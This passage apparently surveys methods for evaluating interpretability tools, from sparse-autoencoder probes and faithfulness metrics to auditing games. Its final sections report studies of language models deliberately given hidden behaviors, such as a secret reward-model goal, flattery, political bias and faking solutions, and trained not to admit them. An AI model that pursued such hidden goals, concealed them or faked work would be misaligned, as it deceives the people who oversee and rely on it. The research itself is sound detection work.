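| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, and uses the result as a direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
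| Linear probe | Learns a direction that separates the two groups of texts | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | Counts words and never looks at activations | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder | Uses the entry whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder with labeled examples | Uses the entry that best separates the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference in means, which takes only one subtraction, beat the autoencoder on both tasks. However, using labeled examples to choose the autoencoder's entry raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Many of the published labels therefore seem to have been wrong or too narrow, while a different entry tracked the concept well. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the result.

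The bag-of-words baseline scored 0.914 on concept detection without using the model, so a method can do well on this task without revealing anything about how the model represents a concept. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any method but was one of the worst at steering, which suggests that a direction that is good for recognizing a concept may be useless for controlling it.

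### A partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders. They replaced the published labels with tags that users had given to their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. An entry that was active mostly on posts tagged "baseball" was labeled "baseball". They excluded entries with little direct effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches per site, and tuned the steering strength for each. On several sites, the entries steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though as a group they still did less well than prompting.

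This confirms that bad labels held autoencoders back, and that some entries can control what a model writes. But Jørgensen and Hansen selected the concepts that their autoencoders represented best, while the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. A fair comparison would train LoRA on the same tags. Jørgensen and Hansen doubt that steering with autoencoders is useful in products, because it damages the model to some degree, and see more value in using it to check whether a label is correct.

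They also consider the comparison with prompting unfair, since companies train these models to follow prompts. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to learn about the model's internals, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants a text about baseball.

### Probes built from autoencoder entries

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on a task where they expected an improvement. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and trained probes on Gemma 2's activations to answer them. The autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 autoencoder entries that differed most between the two answers. The baseline probes used the raw activations with five standard methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision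 trees and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who chooses the best method on validation data, to avoid picking winners after seeing the results. They then measured whether giving the practitioner autoencoder probes as an extra option improved the score on new data. With plenty of data, the practitioner would have chosen an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score would have fallen slightly. Adding the probes also brought no average improvement when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. Autoencoder probes did not beat plain logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts.

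One entry, labeled "mentions of living rooms", shows why unfamiliar texts were a problem. It detected the phrase in English almost perfectly, scoring 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

The choice of baseline changed the conclusion more than once. Autoencoder probes that used only the last token won on 2.2% of datasets. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for probes that use each entry's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of wins rose to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. When those could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. A post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared when the team tried hard to find a strong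 baseline.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025. They wanted to detect harmful intent in requests to a Gemma 2 chat model, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The final test used different datasets and jailbreaks from the training data, and included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

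The baseline, a linear probe on the raw activations, scored 0.999 on the final test. The best single autoencoder entry could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 entries were nearly perfect on texts like those in training but clearly worse on the final test. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected a few meaningful entries to pick up fewer accidental patterns than an unrestricted probe would. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. These results, along with similar negative results from other groups, led the team to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

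Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstruction lost information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the final test than one trained on the original activations. Smith and colleagues are unsure what caused the rest of the problem. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might perform worse than a linear probe.

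A linear probe needs examples of a concept someone has already thought of, whereas an autoencoder can reveal something unexpected. In DeepMind's data, one of the autoencoder entries that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so the team corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well. In a dataset of human and AI writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found an entry that responded to punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a period and the human texts in a space.

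Kantamneni and colleagues were able to reach the same conclusion with logistic regression, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at where it responded most strongly. But they already knew the result from the autoencoder. Smith and colleagues were not sure they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone.

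## Automatic scores and how reliable they are

Kantamneni's and Smith's teams could score their probes by accuracy because every text had a correct label. Explanations rarely come with a correct answer, so researchers rely on automatic scores. To produce these, a program changes the input or the model and records what happens to the output. These tests count as functionally-grounded in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme.

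### Deleting and inserting the important words

Suppose a lender's model reads the note "Applicant missed payments after bankruptcy" and gives refusal a probability of 0.90 (the example is invented). An attribution method ranks "bankruptcy" as the most important word and "missed" as the second. *RISE* (2018), a paper about explaining image classifiers, proposed two scores for such a ranking:

- Deletion. Remove the words one at a time, starting with the most important, and record the probability after each step. With a good ranking it falls quickly, so a small area under the curve is better.
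- Insertion. Start with nothing and add the words in the same order. With a good ranking the probability rises quickly, so a large area is better.

Each area is just an average over the steps. For an input *x* with *d* features, of which *T*<sub>*i*</sub> are the top *i*:

deletion = (1/*d*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*(*x* without *T*<sub>*i*</sub>),  insertion = (1/*d*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*(*T*<sub>*i*</sub> only)

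| Words removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Insertion | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

A deletion area of 0.34 is hard to interpret on its own, because it depends on the model as well as the ranking. Sarpong and Commey therefore compare both curves with the curves for a random order. If removing the words at random gave 0.85, 0.75, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.20, the area would be 0.54, and the ranking would be clearly better than chance.

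DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of tests for language models, use two scores that correspond to single points on these curves. If *r* is the set of words that an explanation picks out, then

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*) = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* only) = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model needed the words in the explanation. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means those words were nearly enough on their own. An explanation can do well on one score and badly on the other. The earlier applicant had a missed payment and a bankruptcy, and either was enough for a refusal. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy has a perfect sufficiency of 1 − 1 = 0. Its comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, which is a bad score, because the model still refuses the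 applicant when the bankruptcy is removed.

Both scores depend on how many tokens the explanation includes, so DeYoung and colleagues average them over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random scores. Attention weights agreed better than LIME with passages people had marked as evidence, but their comprehensiveness was lower, at 0.129. On a dataset of medical trial reports, where the model performed poorly, LIME's comprehensiveness was only 0.006.

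Readers also have to check whether a higher or lower score is better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens at a time and records how often the prediction flips, instead of how far its probability falls, so a large area is good for deletion but bad for insertion.

A researcher can also optimize these scores directly. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a network to produce attributions with the largest possible insertion area. Such a network will do well on insertion, so other tests matter more. Møller and colleagues report that its attributions also pass a test with randomized weights. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a large insertion area shows only that the pixels added so far are enough to make the model confident along that particular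 sequence of altered images.

### Choosing what replaces a deleted feature

To delete an applicant's age, a program has to replace it with another value, and the choice of value can decide which explanation does better on the deletion test. The earlier scoring model gave 2 points per £1,000 of income and 3 per year of age. For an applicant aged 25 who earns £30,000, replacing age with zero lowers the score by 75 points and replacing income with zero lowers it by 60, so an explanation that ranks age first does better. If the program instead uses the average applicant's values, say 24 years and £20,000, replacing age lowers the score by 3 points and replacing income lowers it by 20, so an explanation that ranks income first does better.

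Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that even when the model is linear, which established methods get the best deletion score depends on how the deleted features are replaced. If zeros replace them, integrated gradients and gradient times input are among the best. If the program adds random noise to the features instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best. The deletion ranking also changed with the replacement when they compared more than 15 methods on a standard image classifier.

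Insertion rankings were much more stable in their experiments, but for a bad reason. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement values, such as a gray rectangle, which looks nothing like the training data. The score therefore mostly rewards methods that quickly turn this image into something the network recognizes. About 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from more ordinary ones.

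Picard and colleagues want replacement values that remove information from an image without making it strange. None of the existing ones they tested did both, and the classifier confidently recognized objects in most images made only of replacement values. They propose generating an image for each model that leaves the model's last internal layer inactive. This improved the trade-off but makes the score depend on one more choice.

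### Retraining on the altered data

When a probability falls after deletion, there are two possible causes. The model may have lost information it needed, or it may be reacting to an input unlike any it saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, try to separate them with a procedure called remove-and-retrain (ROAR):

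1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top share, for example 50%, with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the method was at finding informative pixels.

The new network has learned to ignore the average color, so that color should no longer cause errors. Hooker and colleagues tested a network that classified 76.7% of normal images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to the first network, since the remaining 10% of the pixels still contained most of the information.

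They also tried the worst possible ranking on artificial data with 16 features, placing the 12 useless features ahead of the 4 informative ones. Without retraining, accuracy dropped early, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features had been removed.

On real images, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better under ROAR than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine estimates from 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better, but ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single estimate.

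ROAR takes a lot of compute because it requires training new networks for every method and every share of removed pixels. Hooker and colleagues trained five each time. It also tests a different network from the one that the attributions describe. If two regions of an image contain the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if a method removes exactly the pixels that show a bird, the network may still recognize the bird from the outline of the removed area.

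A more serious problem is that a method can improve its ROAR score without revealing anything more about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps with a standard filter that used neither the network nor the image. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant designed to fix some of ROAR's problems.

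The likely reason is that removing pixels according to a blurred map takes out solid patches instead of scattered pixels, which a network can infer from their neighbors. This effect appeared on bird photographs even when the pixels were chosen at random, without using the network. Removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same size left it with 28%.

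Song and colleagues also give a proof based on a simple case. Suppose the correct label is the first of two coin flips. An explanation that always marks the first flip as important will get the best possible ROAR score, even if the model being explained uses only the second, because a model retrained without the first flip can only guess. ROAR is therefore better evidence about which features are informative in a dataset than about which ones a particular model uses.

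### Scoring a circuit

Researchers score a circuit in a similar way. They ablate everything outside it, meaning they overwrite those activations, and check whether the model still behaves as before. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* as

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* is the model's logit for the right answer minus its logit for a particular wrong one (logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities), and ∅ means that everything has been overwritten. If *m* is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and −1 with everything overwritten, then *f* = (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Other researchers leave out *m*(∅) and would report 3/4, or 75%, for the same circuit.

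Such details matter more than they seem to. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make:

| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Attention heads, neurons or sparse features |
| What to overwrite | A whole part, one connection between two parts, or one path through the model |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or the value from another input |
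| Positions in the text | All of them, or only some |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a damaged one |
| Where to intervene | Inside the circuit, or everywhere else |

Miller and colleagues looked at seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices about how to test a circuit. They then retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the answer is "Mary". The original study reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. It described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by overwriting whole attention heads. When Miller and colleagues instead overwrote connections at the positions specified by the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than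 the full model did. Scores were lower when they overwrote connections at every position, or used values from another sentence instead of averages.

Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the score. Suppose the full model's preference is 4.0 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's preferences are 3.0 and 0.5. Averaging the preferences first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. In the real data, a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well.

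Two types of ablation can disagree about whether a connection belongs to a circuit, even when the true circuit is known. This happened in a test on tiny models that a program had compiled from known instructions. One of these models calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". It has a connection that supplies only each letter's position, which is the same for every input. Overwriting the connection with zeros destroys this information, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. But overwriting it with its value from another input changes nothing, so it seems not to belong.

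Which circuit is correct depends partly on the ablation, so replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with values from other inputs can give different circuits that are both right. An earlier study searched for circuits using values from other inputs but checked them against the circuit that zeros would give, and its three search methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the search and the check, and had all three methods search for connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

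### Benchmarks for circuits

Mueller and colleagues respond by fixing many of these choices for everyone. Their benchmark specifies which altered input goes with each original, and it keeps a private test set. To avoid depending on one circuit size, they test circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, then calculate two areas:

CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C*<sub>*k*</sub>) d*k*,  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*<sub>*k*</sub>)| d*k*

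where *k* is the share of connections in the circuit. A high CPR rewards circuits that help the model to get the right answer. A CMD near 0 means that the circuits behave like the model, including where some of its parts push towards the wrong answer. The distinction is important because *f* can exceed 1. In a competition based on the benchmark, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a CPR of 2.43 on the task with names. That is excellent for someone who wants to find the parts that help, but those circuits preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the model did, on average.

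Random circuits had a CMD of 0.75 on this task in GPT-2, and the best methods had 0.02 or 0.03. The benchmark's makers also trained a network to contain a known circuit, so they could check whether each method found the right connections. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the best method scored 0.81. Overwriting each connection in turn, which is slow but exact, scored only 0.28, although it had the best CMD on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have given this method too few examples because it is slow. They add that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together.

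The benchmark's second part tests whether a method can locate a variable of a proposed algorithm, using the interchange test described earlier. The entries of sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. For the variable that holds the answer to a science question, swapping neurons in Gemma 2 gave the predicted output 82% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 70% for swapping autoencoder entries. Distributed alignment search, which learns its directions from the proposed algorithm, reached 88%.

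Arad and colleagues report that a team later improved on these results, partly by using non-linear maps. But Sutter's team could fit flexible maps even to an untrained model, so a non-linear map may score higher because it gives a better account of the model or just because it is more flexible.

### Auditing the scores for sparse autoencoders

A CMD of 0.02 is better than 0.03 only if the difference is larger than the variation between repeated runs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined this and other weaknesses in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. The audit covered six scores:

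| Score | What it tests | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Label prediction | Whether a language model can use an entry's label to predict where the entry is active | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few entries can predict a property of a text, on 5 datasets | 0.012 |
| sae-probes | The same, on 113 datasets | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | Whether editing entries can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing its language | 0.004 |
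| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting entries for gender stops a probe from using gender to predict profession | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting entries for one profession harms only the probe for that profession | 0.083 |

(Several of these scores have more than one version. The gaps for the two probing scores are for 5 entries, and those for SCR and TPP are for deleting 10 and 50 entries.)

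To find the gaps in the last column, Chanin scored one fixed autoencoder five times with different random seeds. As the autoencoder never changed, any variation had to come from the scoring. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five results, two autoencoders that have each been scored once must differ by at least

2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*

The formula includes √2 because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 is the usual 95% threshold when only five runs are available to estimate the noise. For label prediction, *s* is 0.004, so the gap has to be at least 0.016. If a new autoencoder scores 0.845 and the old one 0.839, the difference of 0.006 is well within the noise. By the same formula, scoring each autoencoder five times and comparing the averages would reduce the required gap to about 1.5*s*, or 0.006, making this difference borderline. For TPP, the required gap of 0.083 is almost as large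 as the average score of 0.094.

A consistent score can still measure the wrong thing. For the second test, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five types on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, then calculated how similar each autoencoder's directions were to the true ones. A good score should rank the autoencoders in the same order as that similarity does. Sparse probing did reasonably well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87. But it stopped distinguishing between good autoencoders, because nearly all of them reached 99% accuracy on the easiest tasks while their similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

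TPP had a correlation of −0.03 with the truth at its standard setting, which deletes 10 entries. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at that setting. When it deleted 500 entries, the correlation was −0.64, meaning that better autoencoders tended to get worse scores. Even at the standard setting, a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

The third test followed autoencoders through training, when a measure of quality should generally rise. TPP and SCR both fell when calculated by deleting 500 entries. At its standard setting, SCR still fell for two of the four autoencoders. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR.

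The other scores were better, but many were unreliable for the comparisons that researchers most often need to make. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random seeds, and checked whether the differences between variants stood out from the differences between seeds and between stages of training. They clearly did for only 7 of 34 scores, counting each setting separately. Four of the seven only measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations, and the others are two versions of sae-probes and one part of RAVEL. For several of the rest, including SCR and TPP at common settings, a different variant scored best with each seed, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have picked a winner by luck.

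Label prediction could not be tested with artificial features, because those features have no meaning for a label to describe. Chanin exposed a weakness in it with a different check, shuffling an autoencoder's decoder, the part that turns active entries back into activations, so that each entry wrote the direction belonging to another. The label-prediction score was 0.790 before and after. The two probing scores also barely changed, because all three depend only on when entries are active, not on what they write. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A label can therefore describe accurately when an entry is active and still not help an engineer predict what turning it up will do. SCR and TPP passed this check but failed the other tests, so a score that passes one check may still be a bad one.

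### Testing measures of written reasons

The measures for written reasons need the same treatment, and Zaman and Srivastava's experiment with false capitals was an audit of this type. Each test case has a reason *u* that matches the facts given to the model and a reason *v* that does not. The researchers count how often a measure *F* prefers the right one:

*D* = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*F*(*u*) > *F*(*v*)]

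Guessing gives 0.5. These are some of the results Zaman and Srivastava report for two language models:

| Measure | Checking facts, Qwen | Checking facts, Gemma | Analogies, Qwen | Analogies, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| Comparing contributions (CC-SHAP) | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.318 | 0.939 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.561 | 0.509 |
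| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The first measure looked excellent on one model but was usually wrong on the other. Paraphrasing was the most consistent measure, beating chance significantly in five of eight cases, though never by much. On questions requiring several steps of reasoning, no measure was significantly better than chance.

The scores near zero look worse than they are because the formula counts ties as failures. Simulatability gives each reason a simple verdict, and when both reasons get the same one, *F*(*u*) is not greater than *F*(*v*). A score of 0.013 therefore doesn't mean that the measure scored the wrong reason higher 98.7% of the time. Measures that record how far a probability moves rarely produce ties. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded how much the answer's probability changed instead of whether the answer changed, the score of the test that cuts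 the reasoning short rose from 0.030 to 0.752 for Qwen on fact-checking.

An audit like this also depends on whether the supposedly known answer is right. If the model did not use the false facts, neither reason is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the matching reason was less surprising to each edited model than the other reason. It nearly always was on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on analogies, perhaps because the false capitals conflicted with facts the models had learned too well. The highest result in the table, 0.939, comes from the analogies, so it is poor evidence for CC-SHAP.

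## Testing tools on language models with hidden or unexplained behavior

Zaman and Srivastava could audit their measures because they had planted the false capitals themselves. An auditing game uses planted behavior for a test that is closer to real work. One team trains a language model to behave in some hidden way, and investigators who don't know what the behavior is try to find it. By giving an interpretability tool to some investigators and not to others, researchers can calculate its uplift:

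uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

### From human teams to AI agents

Marks and colleagues proposed such games in 2025. Their target model had a secret goal of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. One symptom was recommending bottled water too often. Three of the four teams that played found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

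People can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also differ in skill, and experts are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and can use tools. Agents don't remember earlier attempts, so researchers can run the same game many times and average the results. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. But the researchers had developed the agents on this game, so the success rates may not carry over to other games.

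*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer tool on the same target. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of a language model. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Agents with this tool found the root cause of the target's behavior more often than agents without it, and could do so without seeing the training data. The descriptions usually get the general theme right but sometimes contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions.

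### AuditBench

Success on one target model may depend on that model's peculiarities. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 behaviors. One model flatters its users, another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another fakes solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behavior in two ways, using either sample conversations that show it or invented documents that describe it. They then gave the models either weaker or stronger training not to admit to the behavior, which makes four models per behavior.

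The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 configurations and ran each 16 times on every model, for 11,648 runs.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Looks inside the model? | Success |
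|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the target writes the user's message | No | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers whose first words the tool supplies | No | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques, but without batches | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 test conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
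| Steering towards honesty, by adding a direction to the activations | Yes | 22.3% |

For the batches, another language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the tool returns all the target's responses at once. The best tool gives the target the beginning of a text without chat formatting and lets it continue. This worked very well on models trained on documents, with success rates of 86.6% and 82.6%, probably because continuing a text resembles what those models did in training. It helped much less on models trained on conversations.

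AuditBench also included five tools that use the target's internals. Two were forms of steering, and one was a sparse autoencoder. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their average effect depended on the target:

| How the researchers planted the behavior | Training against admitting it | Average effect of internal tools |
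|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Almost none (about 34% with or without) |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

Even the gain in the first row may be somewhat overstated, because Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all of which had the weaker training. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points.

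Some tools had large effects on single models that the averages don't show. One target, which was among the 12 used for tuning, was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, because entries about AI governance led the agent to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the batch tools reached 15 without using the model's internals. Another target gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this. But when a tool had the target write the user's messages, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the two versions with weaker training.

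### When evidence doesn't help the agent

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three causes.

Agents often don't use the tool, or use it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never tried it. When agents could supply the first words of an answer, they often chose words the target would have said anyway. The batches mattered so much because they do the same thing many times without relying on the agent's judgment.

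A noisy tool can also distract an agent from a better approach. Targets steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation. On the document-trained models with weaker training, the summaries lowered success by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

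Finally, it is easier to recognize evidence for a known behavior than to work out the behavior from the evidence. For the target that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder returned an entry labeled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Someone who knows the behavior can see the connection at once, but the agents just asked general questions about puzzles and code. Agents also misread evidence when they had no internal tools. One target became increasingly peppy over a conversation, and agents mistook this for sycophancy even though the Petri summaries described it directly.

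### Separating the tool from the questions

When an agent with a tool succeeds, the tool may only have prompted it to ask a better question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder. They express the possible benefit of a tool as

0 ≤ Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Acc is the best accuracy any investigator could reach in predicting the model's decision *Y* on a new case *X*, given some past decisions *D*, the model's own explanation *V* and perhaps the tool's output *W*. *I* measures how much *W* reveals about *Y* beyond everything else the investigator has. If the model's explanation already reveals the rule, *I* is zero and no tool can help. The lower limit is zero because a perfect investigator would ignore a useless tool. The agents in AuditBench were not perfect, so a tool could make them perform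 worse.

To control what the explanations revealed, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models gave true explanations of their rule, some gave false explanations based on other facts, and some had no training in explaining themselves. An agent saw ten decisions, proposed a rule, and used it to predict 90 more.

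| What the agent saw besides the ten decisions | Accuracy, no training in explaining | Accuracy, true explanations | Accuracy, false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching, a gradient-based attribution method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
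| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanations of itself were truthful, asking for them worked best. Otherwise only the gradient-based methods helped. For the facts with only two possible values, Zhong and colleagues checked what each tool's scores depended on. Whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in the relevance patching scores, but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens scores. Almost half of the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which fact was being scored. The logit lens might give color a high score for every car, for example, whether or not color was part of the model's rule. An agent can't recover the rule from such scores, however well it uses them.

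These models were small, and their rules were far simpler than anything an auditor is likely to face. Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that fails under these easy conditions is unlikely to succeed under harder ones. This is reasonable as long as models with planted rules resemble ordinary models in the ways that matter to the tool.

### How planting a behavior affects the result

Planting can leave traces that make a behavior too easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues demonstrated this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran random web text through 33 models with planted behaviors and through the originals, then averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens:

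δ = average of (*h*<sub>trained</sub> − *h*<sub>original</sub>)

The difference, δ, reflected the planted behavior even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, δ translated into words like "culinary". An agent that received this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed these traces from δ.

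Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, asked how much the method of planting a behavior matters when the behavior stays the same. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behavior.) They planted three harmless behaviors in two small models: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that, with few exceptions, all versions showed a given behavior about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might do better on one version only because that version showed the behavior more often.

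The tools' success still varied widely, and no training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to read. The ranking of methods changed with the behavior, the tool and sometimes the original model. Changing only the source of the training data also affected the results, but changing its order had very little effect in the one family where this was tested. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a behavior. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four.

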